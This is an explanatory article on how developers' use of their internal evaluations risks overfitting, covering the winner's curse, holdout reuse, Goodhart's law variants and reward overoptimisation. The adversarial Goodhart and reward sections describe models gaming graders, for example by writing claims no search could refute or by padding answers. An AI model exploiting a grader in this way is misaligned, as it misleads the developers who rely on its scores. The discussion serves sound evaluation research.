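# Training to a developer's own evaluations, and the risk of overfitting them

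## How a developer's own tests enter training decisions

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test them constantly during development. An internal evaluation is a test that a developer writes and runs on its own models, usually with unpublished prompts and grading rules. Developers use the results to decide what to change in training, and they publish some of the same results at release as evidence that the new model improves on the old one. These two uses are hard to combine because the more developers use a score to guide training, the greater the risk of overfitting, where the model comes to fit the test better than it fits the ability the developer wanted to measure.

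One example is a claim about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the safety document for a new version of ChatGPT, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than its predecessor's on three internal sets of prompts. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how OpenAI had used those prompts, and others like them, before the final measurement.

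In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training and can run tests on any of them.

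### Prompts, grader and metric

An evaluation consists of prompts (questions or tasks), a grader that marks the answers, and a metric that turns the marks into a number. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the output against an answer key, or another language model.

OpenAI tests for hallucination with three sets of prompts: conversations typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT use, conversations that users had flagged for factual errors in earlier models, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI chose prompts that a model is especially likely to get wrong, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not describe everyday use.

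Open-ended questions like these have no answer key, so OpenAI uses a language model with web access to look for errors. Such a grader usually breaks an answer into factual claims, searches for evidence on each, and marks each one right or wrong. Every step can fail. The grader may count one sentence as a single claim or as four. It may mark a true claim false because it found an outdated page, or pass an invented detail because nothing online contradicts it. These mistakes do limited harm to a comparison if they affect both models equally, but they do more if training has pushed one model toward the sort of answer the grader tends to pass.

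The measured error rate also depends on how errors are counted. The claim-level error rate is the share of all factual claims that are wrong, while the response-level error rate is the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are wrong and that the errors fall at random. An answer with *n* claims then contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 33% for twenty claims and 18% for ten. A developer could therefore cut the response-level rate by almost half by making answers half as long, with no gain in accuracy per claim. Padding answers with safe, obvious statements would lower the claim-level rate without removing any errors.

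A third way of counting includes abstentions, when a model declines to answer or says it doesn't know. For example, one model might answer all of 100 questions and get 70 right, while another answers 60, gets 50 right and declines the other 40. The second model makes two thirds fewer errors (10 instead of 30) but also gives 20 fewer correct answers. That may be a good trade in medicine but probably isn't in a trivia game. Readers need the abstention rate to judge, and OpenAI's hallucination results for GPT-5.6 give claim-level and response-level rates without it.

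### Why developers keep tests of their own

Questions from public tests, usually called benchmarks, tend to leak from the internet into the text on which later models train. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents an extreme case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Given one problem from HumanEval, a public set of short programming exercises, the model solved it and then wrote out the next problems in the set, with their official solutions and even a typo from the original. Across repeated runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way. When leaked questions earned no credit, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among four models. Two of the others lost less than two points, so leakage on this scale is not universal.

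OpenAI had a related problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering tasks that it had published in August 2024. The best scores had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were hard or broken. It audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that leading models could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different public test, SWE-Bench Pro. The company also began building its own unpublished tests.

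Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models score near its apparent ceiling and can't be reliably told apart. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when the models clearly differ. By this measure, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks showed saturation. A speaker on *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast episode from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, said that most benchmarks stay useful for months and very good ones for a year or two. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that frontier models' scores on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3%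 to 80.3% in eight months.

Keeping a test private helps prevent leaks, but there is less reason to expect it to prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets made little difference here, although this is weak evidence because only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private. OpenAI's experience is consistent with their finding, since its older internal tests for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated". It replaced them with harder tests built around cases that its existing models still handled badly.

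Private tests are also attractive because they can resemble the product. OpenAI, for example, can draw on ChatGPT traffic, including conversations that users flag for errors. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a model that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and journalistic work. They added automated tests for it and tried to make the scores match human judgement as closely as possible. Such tests are more useful than another general exam to a company with customers in those fields.

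### Training, development and held-out data

Machine learning practitioners have long divided their examples into training data, from which the model learns, development data, on which they compare versions of the model, and held-out data, which they don't use until the model is final. A model can do well on training data by memorising it. Development data guards against that, but it becomes less reliable each time someone uses it to make a choice, because the winning version may have scored higher partly because of quirks in those examples. Only the held-out data has had no influence on the model. Some developers of openly documented models apply the same rule to whole benchmarks. For example, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) separates the tests that guided development from a suite that played no part in it.

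Held-out and private are different properties. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model trains on programs it wrote itself and then takes an 889-item exam in the programming language Lua. A separate program holds the exam, grades each new version of the model and reports only an aggregate result. The exam file is public, but the exam counts as held-out because the model never reads it. A company's internal evaluation may instead be private but serve as development data, because nobody outside can see it but the people who build the model consult it every week.

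### Five uses of one score

Developers use internal scores in at least five ways, and the pressure on the metric grows from one to the next.

| Use | What the developer does with the score | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tests the finished model and publishes the result | Monitoring |
| Gating | Holds back a model that misses a threshold | Monitoring while models pass, selection once one fails |
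| Choosing | Keeps the checkpoint, data mix or recipe that scores best | Selection |
| Mining failures | Builds training data or practice tasks from the wrong answers | Direct optimisation |
| Rewarding | Trains the model on the grader's marks | Direct optimisation |

Monitoring here means reading a score to learn how a model behaves, without letting the score affect which model the developer trains or keeps. Selection means using the score to pick among versions or recipes. Direct optimisation means training the model on the score itself, or on data or rewards built to raise it. They are ordered this way partly because each passes more information from the test into the model than the one before. A gate gives one yes or no per candidate, and choosing among 32 checkpoints gives one pick out of 32. A reward gives a number for every answer the model writes in training, possibly millions.

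A hypothetical factuality test has 1,000 prompts from past conversations and a grader with web access. The model now in service gets 8% of its claims wrong on this test. In the mildest case, the team finishes the successor without consulting the test, then runs the test once, gets an error rate of 6%, and reports it in the release notes. Because the result didn't influence any decision about the new model, 6% is a fair estimate of how often its claims are wrong on prompts of this kind, as long as the grader is sound.

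Now suppose that the company forbids the release of any model with a measured error rate above 8%. If a candidate's true error rate is 8.5% and the measurements have a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, it has a 16% chance of passing. If the team tries up to five times, making small changes between attempts that do nothing for accuracy, the chance that at least one attempt passes by luck rises to about 58%. Gates of this general type exist, though they often leave room for judgement. OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol even though it did significantly worse than its predecessor on a test of simulated conversations about self-harm, citing experiments with live use that had shown no increase in undesirable responses.

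Using tests to choose between options is more routine. The team might test twenty checkpoints from one training run and keep the best, or compare a data mix heavy in medical text with one heavy in legal text. Ordinary training software supports this. For example, Thinking Machines, a company that offers tools for training models, documents a setting that runs chosen tests at regular intervals during training. Chen and colleagues tuned the data mixture for Thomson's post-training by Bayesian optimisation, a search method that tries to improve a numerical score by using the results of the mixtures tried so far to propose the next one.

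The score differences behind these choices are often small. In his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert, who helped build the open Tülu and Olmo models, describes running the same tests three times on each of 14 models. Most scores had a standard deviation of between 0.25 and 1.5 points. If a team picks the best of twenty checkpoints on a half-point lead, that lead may well be noise.

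To mine failures, a team first reads the model's wrong answers. Suppose the hypothetical model often gets drug doses wrong and invents court cases. The team can write several thousand new questions about doses and case law, attach correct answers, and add them to the training data. It can also build an environment, a program that sets tasks and scores attempts during reinforcement learning. The score can improve even if none of the 1,000 test prompts enters training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the term "benchmaxxing" for the equivalent practice with public benchmarks, where a developer trains on examples that resemble the test items but not on the items themselves. Some of the improvement may be real, since a model that has practised on drug doses may get more of them right for actual patients. But the test will overstate the general gain if the model has improved only on doses and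 case law.

The last step is to use the grader as the reward. The model answers a large number of prompts, the grader marks the claims, and training favours answers with fewer errors. Technically this takes little extra work. Manning's *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a textbook chapter, points out that a score for, say, faithfulness to a source document is structurally the same kind of signal that a reinforcement learning algorithm uses. The chapter treats how well the score works in that role as a separate question. Lambert sees training and evaluation moving toward shared environment code, so that a team writes a task once and uses it both to improve the model and to measure it. That saves effort, but a flaw in the grader then affects both training and measurement. A developer might keep its 1,000 test prompts out of training and still use the same grader to reward the model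 on other prompts, in which case only the prompts are held out. If the grader passes vague statements, the model can learn to be vague, and its test score will rise.

### When reading a score becomes optimising it

These categories are harder to separate in practice. Suppose the company has no gate, automated search or factuality reward, and its engineers only look at the factuality score every week. One week it worsens from 8% to 9% after a change in the data, so they undo the change. A month later a different change brings it to 7%, and they keep that one. After thirty such decisions, the engineers have used the score to shape the training recipe, as a search algorithm would, but by hand and more slowly. Nobody set out to optimise the score, and each engineer could truthfully say that the team only monitors it.

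It makes sense for a developer to act when its tests show that hallucination has got worse, since ignoring the result would not help users. After a score has guided many training decisions, it can still help with the next one, but it is a poorer basis for telling the public how far the model has improved.

Lambert thinks this is normal. He writes in lecture slides that evaluations inside the laboratories are "more of a training target than a monitoring lens", and that teams push up the scores on fifty or more priority tests. He is an informed practitioner, but his summary does not document what any one company does. It fits one purpose OpenAI gives for its hallucination prompts, to provide "a sensitive research signal over time", because researchers act on such signals.

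Every metric is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the developer wants. For example, graded errors on 1,000 prompts are a proxy for truthfulness in use. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the wording now known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Lambert says that optimising a proxy hard enough always breaks it. That is a stronger claim than in most of the theory, where the damage depends on how the proxy and the goal differ and on how hard the developer optimises the proxy.

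OpenAI has tried to close one such gap in its health tests. HealthBench scores a model's answers to health questions against a list of things that a good answer should contain, and a longer answer has more chances to include them. OpenAI notes that long answers can therefore raise the score without making the model safer or more useful, so it adjusts for length. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers there averaged 2,894 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 56.6 to 54.0. A developer can make this kind of correction only if it already knows how the proxy can mislead. If a factuality grader has an unknown weakness, a rise in scores may partly come from answers that exploit it.

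## What theory predicts when a score is selected or optimised

A score can improve without the model getting better at what the developer cares about. Theory describes several ways this can happen and, for some of them, gives an estimate of the false gain. The simplest is that a developer choosing the highest-scoring version may pick one that scored well by luck, which can happen even if the grader has no flaws and nobody tries to game the test.

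### Picking the best of twenty checkpoints

Suppose a developer tests twenty checkpoints for factuality on 500 prompts, and a grader marks whether each answer contains an error. Across all the prompts users might send, every checkpoint makes an error in 10% of its answers. Their measured error rates will still differ, because the 500 prompts are only a sample. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500), or about 1.34 percentage points.

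If the twenty scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the lowest will on average be 1.87 standard errors below the true rate. The winning checkpoint will therefore score about 10 − 1.87 × 1.34 = 7.5%. It is no better than a predecessor that also errs 10% of the time, but its score makes it look as if errors have fallen by 25%. On 500 new prompts, it would err on about 10%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It shrinks as the test gets larger and grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 5,000 prompts, the best of twenty checkpoints would score about 9.2%. With 500 prompts, the best of a hundred would score about 6.6%.

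The assumption of independence makes the problem look worse than it usually is. Checkpoints from one training run answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones. If the 500 prompts happen to be unusually hard, all twenty error rates go up together, so only the noise that differs between checkpoints affects which one wins. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of that noise is 1.34 × √(1 − 0.7), or about 0.73 points. The winner then scores about 10 − 1.87 × 0.73 = 8.6%, and the apparent reduction in error falls from 25% to 14%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) supports this reasoning for image classifiers. It found that contemporary models were highly similar, and that this similarity allowed a test set to be reused more before overfitting, both in theory and in experiments.

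Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain the 60% cut that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. If twenty independent checkpoints each had a true error rate of 10%, the best of them would on average show a cut that large only on a test with fewer than about 90 prompts. But many claimed improvements are much smaller, and the same calculation would help show whether luck could explain them.

Developers can partly correct for the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly resamples the test items to estimate how much luck has inflated the winning score, then adjusts the score. In its simulations, the correction reduced the inflation, but models half a point apart remained hard to rank.

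The bias can also work against a new model. When a developer picks the best of several models and later tests an update on the same items, the update has to beat a score that luck has already inflated, so the reported gain may be too small. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that this keeps the rate of false upgrades at or below the intended level, provided that answers are marked right or wrong, items are sampled independently, and updates do not depend on the earlier test results. The protection is less certain in ordinary development, where engineers often design an update after studying what the old model got wrong.

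### Reusing one test many times

The calculation for twenty checkpoints assumes that all of them exist before anyone runs the test. More often, developers run a test and use the results to decide what to train next. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can produce much larger errors.

In the baseline case, without adaptation, a developer fixes *k* models in advance and tests them on *n* prompts. The probability that at least one measured error rate is off by more than ε is then at most 2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*). *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from this bound, which combines a limit on the error of one average (Hoeffding's inequality) with a sum over all *k* models. For 100 models and 10,000 prompts, it gives 95% confidence that every score is within 2.0 points of the truth. For 1,000 models, the margin is 2.3 points. The margin grows in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*),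 so testing many more models widens it only slightly.

Blum and Hardt show how adaptation can break this guarantee. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and a hidden answer key. Someone who knows none of the answers submits 100 sheets of random guesses and sees each score. They keep the sheets that scored above 50%, then build a new sheet from the majority answer to each question. Each sheet they kept agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small bits of luck. The new sheet scores well on the test but would get about 50% on new questions.

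The error from this attack grows in proportion to √(*k* / *n*). With *k* = 100 and *n* = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the two formulas give 2.1 points for choices fixed in advance and 10 points for the adaptive worst case. The constants matter, because the attack as described would reach only about 52.3%, compared with about 51.3% for the best single random sheet. With 1,000 submissions, however, the attack would reach about 57%, while the best single sheet would still be below 52%.

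Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a procedure many analysts would consider careful can overfit a holdout set. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that also correlated in the holdout set, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the same holdout set was over 63%. The holdout set no longer gave a fair test of the classifier because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

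Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout that controls what analysts can learn from the holdout set. Analysts can study the training set freely, but only the program can read the holdout set. When an analyst submits a model, the program computes its average score on both sets. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold (4 points in the experiment, plus random noise), the program returns the training score, which the analyst already knew, so the analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted by much. If the gap is larger, the program returns the holdout score with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

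The noise keeps any single holdout example from having much influence on the answers, so the analyst can't tune a model to particular examples. Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in *n*, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation with random labels, it gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. But the simulation used looser settings than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use.

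Blum and Hardt designed their mechanism, the Ladder, for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. It stores the best score so far and computes each new model's error rate on the hidden data. If the new rate beats the previous best by more than a set step, such as one point, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the competitor can't tell whether the new model was slightly better, equal or much worse. With steps of one point, going from an error rate of 50% to 40% can produce at most ten new scores, however many models the competitor submits. The Ladder's worst-case error grows in proportion to (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). Again ignoring constants, that is about 8 points for 100 submissions to a test of 10,000 items, and about 10 points for 10,000 submissions, where √(*k* / *n*) reaches 100 points.

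Both mechanisms work because they reveal so little. If everything a developer has learned from a test fits into *b* bits, it could have led to at most 2^*b* models, and the formula for models fixed in advance applies to all of them at once. The team that made thirty decisions to keep or undo a change while watching a test of 1,000 prompts would have received 30 bits if it had seen only "keep" or "undo" each time. The formula then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the final model's measured error rate is within about 11 points of its true rate. That margin is too wide to be useful for a model with an error rate of 8%. With 10,000 prompts, it would be about 3.5 points. A team that sees the actual scores or reads the wrong answers receives much more than 30 bits.

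These are worst cases, and real reuse often does less harm. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rerun a Kaggle photo-quality competition with 1,785 submissions. The rankings were nearly the same as on the ordinary leaderboard, which had shown little overfitting. They suggest that people who check only whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder by hand. Researchers have also tested how much harm reuse does by rebuilding well-known benchmarks with new questions.

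In automated loops, the risk of overfitting is greater when the test is small. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a test. With 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Stricter rules for accepting a change did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias, but with so few items a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

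All of this theory assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what the developer cares about and that the grader marks the responses correctly. Thresholdout, the Ladder and larger tests reduce the risk of fitting the quirks of particular prompts. They don't correct a grader that rewards the wrong thing, and adding prompts in that case only estimates the flawed score more precisely.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

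*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the breakdowns that Goodhart's law describes, or "Goodhart effects", into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is a more general form of the winner's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for favourable noise. Suppose the twenty checkpoints have true error rates that vary around 10% with a standard deviation of one point. On the same 500-prompt test, with independent noise, the winner would have a measured error rate of about 6.9% on average, but a true error rate of about 8.9%. Choosing it gives a real improvement, but only about a third as much as the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant note that no imperfect metric can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that it is also the easiest form of Goodhart's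 law to correct, because a developer who knows how noisy the test is can use Bayes' rule to discount the winning score.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a model outside the range in which the proxy worked. For example, a developer might check its grader against human experts on answers with five to ten factual claims and find close agreement. Training then favours answers with sixty claims, but the grader runs out of searches after the first twenty and passes the rest without checking them. The agreement with experts held only for the shorter answers. *Embedded Agency* considers this type harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sharp and come with little warning. Statistical corrections offer little help because the developer has no data from the new range.

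In causal Goodhart, the developer's own action removes the reason the proxy and the goal are correlated. Answers with many citations might be more accurate because both come from a thorough search. If the developer rewards citations, the model can add them without searching more thoroughly or becoming more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may be correlated with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar problem in schools, where students' scores on two tests may be closely correlated. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, both scores can rise while the correlation weakens.

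Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. In the usual story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. In factuality work, the second agent could be a contractor who earns a fee for each error found in training data and plants some that are easy to find. It could also be the model itself, if it has learned how the grader works and writes claims that no web search could refute. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this type out of its experiments because the models of 2022 were not capable enough for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

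This classification helps a developer think about what could go wrong, but does not predict how often each type occurs or how much damage it does. The types also overlap. A model that pads its answers with citations may be exploiting a causal mistake while also moving into a range where nobody has checked the grader.

### Rare errors with very large rewards

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak if further optimisation of a proxy becomes useless for the true goal, and strong if it becomes harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur, with long tails making harm more likely.

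*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the same question for reinforcement learning on language models. It writes the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the error in the reward. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. They hope that a model that stays close to the original won't find answers that fool the reward.

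Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails for heavy-tailed errors. Suppose that a grading flaw gives one kind of answer a reward of 1,000, while normal answers earn between 0 and 10. If training raises the frequency of that answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, the average reward goes up by about 10, as much as the best normal answer earns. Yet the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08 nats, because 99% of the answers haven't changed. Users gain nothing from the higher reward. As the outliers become more extreme, the average reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero and the true value stays the same.

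Light-tailed errors give a more hopeful result. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models (models trained to score answers), and the evidence mostly pointed to light tails. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards. If a model used the highest-reward string in 1% of its answers, its average reward would rise by only 0.026, while its KL divergence would rise by more than 13 nats.

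The theory doesn't settle what happens in practice, for two reasons. The catastrophic result shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but training may never find them. The hopeful result assumes that the grader's errors are independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this is false of real reward models. They describe a case where the errors are light-tailed and average out to zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. Picking the highest scores then yields mostly mediocre answers that the grader overrated. Dependence of this kind may explain why, in experiments, true quality can fall under heavy optimisation even when the reward looks light-tailed.

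A factuality score based on the share of claims that are wrong lies between 0 and 1, so no single answer can receive an enormous reward. A score that rewards each verified claim has no upper limit, so one very long answer could outweigh hundreds of normal ones. Bounded rewards prevent the catastrophic case, but a model can still exploit a bounded score in all the ways that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

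### What different scoring rules reward

Optimising for a test can also make a model behave worse even when the grader makes no mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this has happened across the field because most tests reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues begin with pre-training. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. They prove that, under certain conditions, a pre-trained model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors, but only for models that closely match the statistics of their training text, as pre-trained models tend to. Post-training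 could remove these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know".

Right-or-wrong scoring discourages models from saying "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. So it maximises its expected score by always answering, even if *p* is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way. The other, WildBench, used a graded scale on which "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer with some hallucinations.

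Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence level stated in the question. If the model's confidence in its answer is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average. This is greater than zero only when *p* > *t*, so a model gains by answering only if its confidence is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for *t* = 0.5, 3 points for *t* = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3), and 9 points for *t* = 0.9.

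OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, shows how much the scoring rule matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Right-or-wrong scoring ranks the older model higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting just 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking.

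Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't be enough while hundreds of other tests reward guessing. This seems plausible, but their proof covers only what an ideal test-taker should do if it knows the scoring rule, not how much benchmark scoring has shaped any actual model. Their main examples are also single questions with one right answer, and they acknowledge that a long answer can contain several errors, some more serious than others.

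Tests that count only errors create the opposite incentive, which is to abstain. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and a right answer earns nothing, a model that never answers gets the best possible score. Claim-level error rates reward padding, and they also create a subtler incentive to leave things out. If 8% of a model's claims are wrong, removing a claim that has a 10% chance of being wrong will tend to lower the rate, even if a user would have wanted to know it. A developer who optimises this rate could get a model that is more accurate per claim but less helpful.

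### Specialising in the tested tasks

Even a test with good scoring rules covers only some of what people use a model for. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what a developer will do if it knows which tasks will be scored, assuming that no test questions have leaked into training. For example, a developer that knows a factuality test covers medicine, law and finance can collect more training data in those fields and neglect history or local news, without seeing any test prompts.

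The setup is a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each task in a large set is weighted by how much it matters to society. The evaluator wants high weighted average performance across the whole set but knows only some of the tasks. The developer knows a different subset, which may include tasks from its own private tests. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score. The developer then picks a model to maximise its expected score, and the evaluator runs the test.

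If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any such test, there are possible sets of tasks and weights for which the developer's best choice is not the best one for society. The theorem does not show that this happens with every real test.

Their remedy is to keep the tasks private and draw them at random. A developer that doesn't know which tasks will be drawn should prepare for all those it thinks possible, including ones the evaluator has never heard of. In the simplest version, with one random task, the loss to society is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the true weights. *B* is the largest difference that any two models can show on any task. Since the loss can't exceed *B* anyway, the bound is informative only when the distance,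 which runs from 0 to 1, is below a quarter, so the developer's beliefs need to be fairly accurate.

A single random task gives a very noisy score, so an evaluator will want to use more tasks. But each round of testing shows the developer more of what the evaluator tends to ask. With *k* tasks per round, the noise variance falls in proportion to 1/*k*, while the bound on the loss after *t* rounds is 4*B* · *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), where *N* is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks in total and eight per round, this bound stops being informative after about 17 rounds.

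The evaluator can counteract this by finding gaps in its coverage, for instance through user complaints about failures its tests missed, and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the abilities behind the tasks into eight skills and gave the evaluator tasks that covered only four. Without these corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With them, it rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which Truong and colleagues say is how many public benchmarks operate.

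The model leaves out some practical problems. A developer's beliefs about a future test are hard to observe, and adding tasks is slow. HELM, a large public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to audit.

Truong and colleagues had outside evaluators in mind, and the benefit of keeping an evaluation private depends on the evaluator being separate from the developer. The people who train a model may know exactly which fields their company's internal evaluation covers, which makes it much like a published test for them. A company could restore some uncertainty about what will be tested by having a separate team draw tasks at random from a broad and changing pool, without telling the people who decide what goes into training which tasks were chosen.

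## How far scores fall when a test is rebuilt

The worst-case formulas imply that a test developers have reused thousands of times could be almost worthless. Researchers can check whether this happens by writing a new test in the same way as the old one and running existing models on both. Nobody can have tuned those models to the new questions, which didn't exist when the models were trained.

A model may score lower on the new test for at least three reasons. The old questions may have leaked into its training data. Its developers may have used scores on the old test to guide their choices, which can cause adaptive overfitting even without a leak. Or the new test may be harder, in which case the old score wasn't inflated. Much of the work in these studies goes into distinguishing between these explanations.

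### New photographs for old classifiers

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt two of the most widely used tests in machine learning, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both tests measure how well a program names the object in a photograph, and researchers had been tuning models on them for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues drew new photographs from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, producing 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

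Every model scored lower on the rebuilt tests. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the top model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The better and mostly newer models tended to lose less. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had had the longest to learn from the old test. A model's new accuracy on ImageNet was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model that scored one point higher than another on the old test tended to score slightly more than one point higher on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the multiplier was 1.69. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either test.

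Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. They asked at least ten paid workers whether each candidate image for the new ImageNet test showed the named object, and used the answers to build three versions of the test. In the version closest to the original, an average of 73% of workers selected each image, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points in the version with 85% agreement and rose by 2.1 points in the version with 93%. The labels were correct in all three versions, so a detail of how the researchers chose the images changed scores by about 14 points.

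Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that even the closest version was harder than it looked. Ten workers give only a noisy measure of agreement, so choosing images by that measure lets in some that scored well by luck, as can happen when a developer picks the best of twenty checkpoints. After measuring agreement again and correcting for the bias, they could account for all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall. Some of the remainder could still be adaptive overfitting. If overfitting had lowered every model's score on the new test by about the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same, and Recht and colleagues could not have detected it.

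### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. It usually splits the test examples at random into two parts, so neither should be harder than the other. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the winner.

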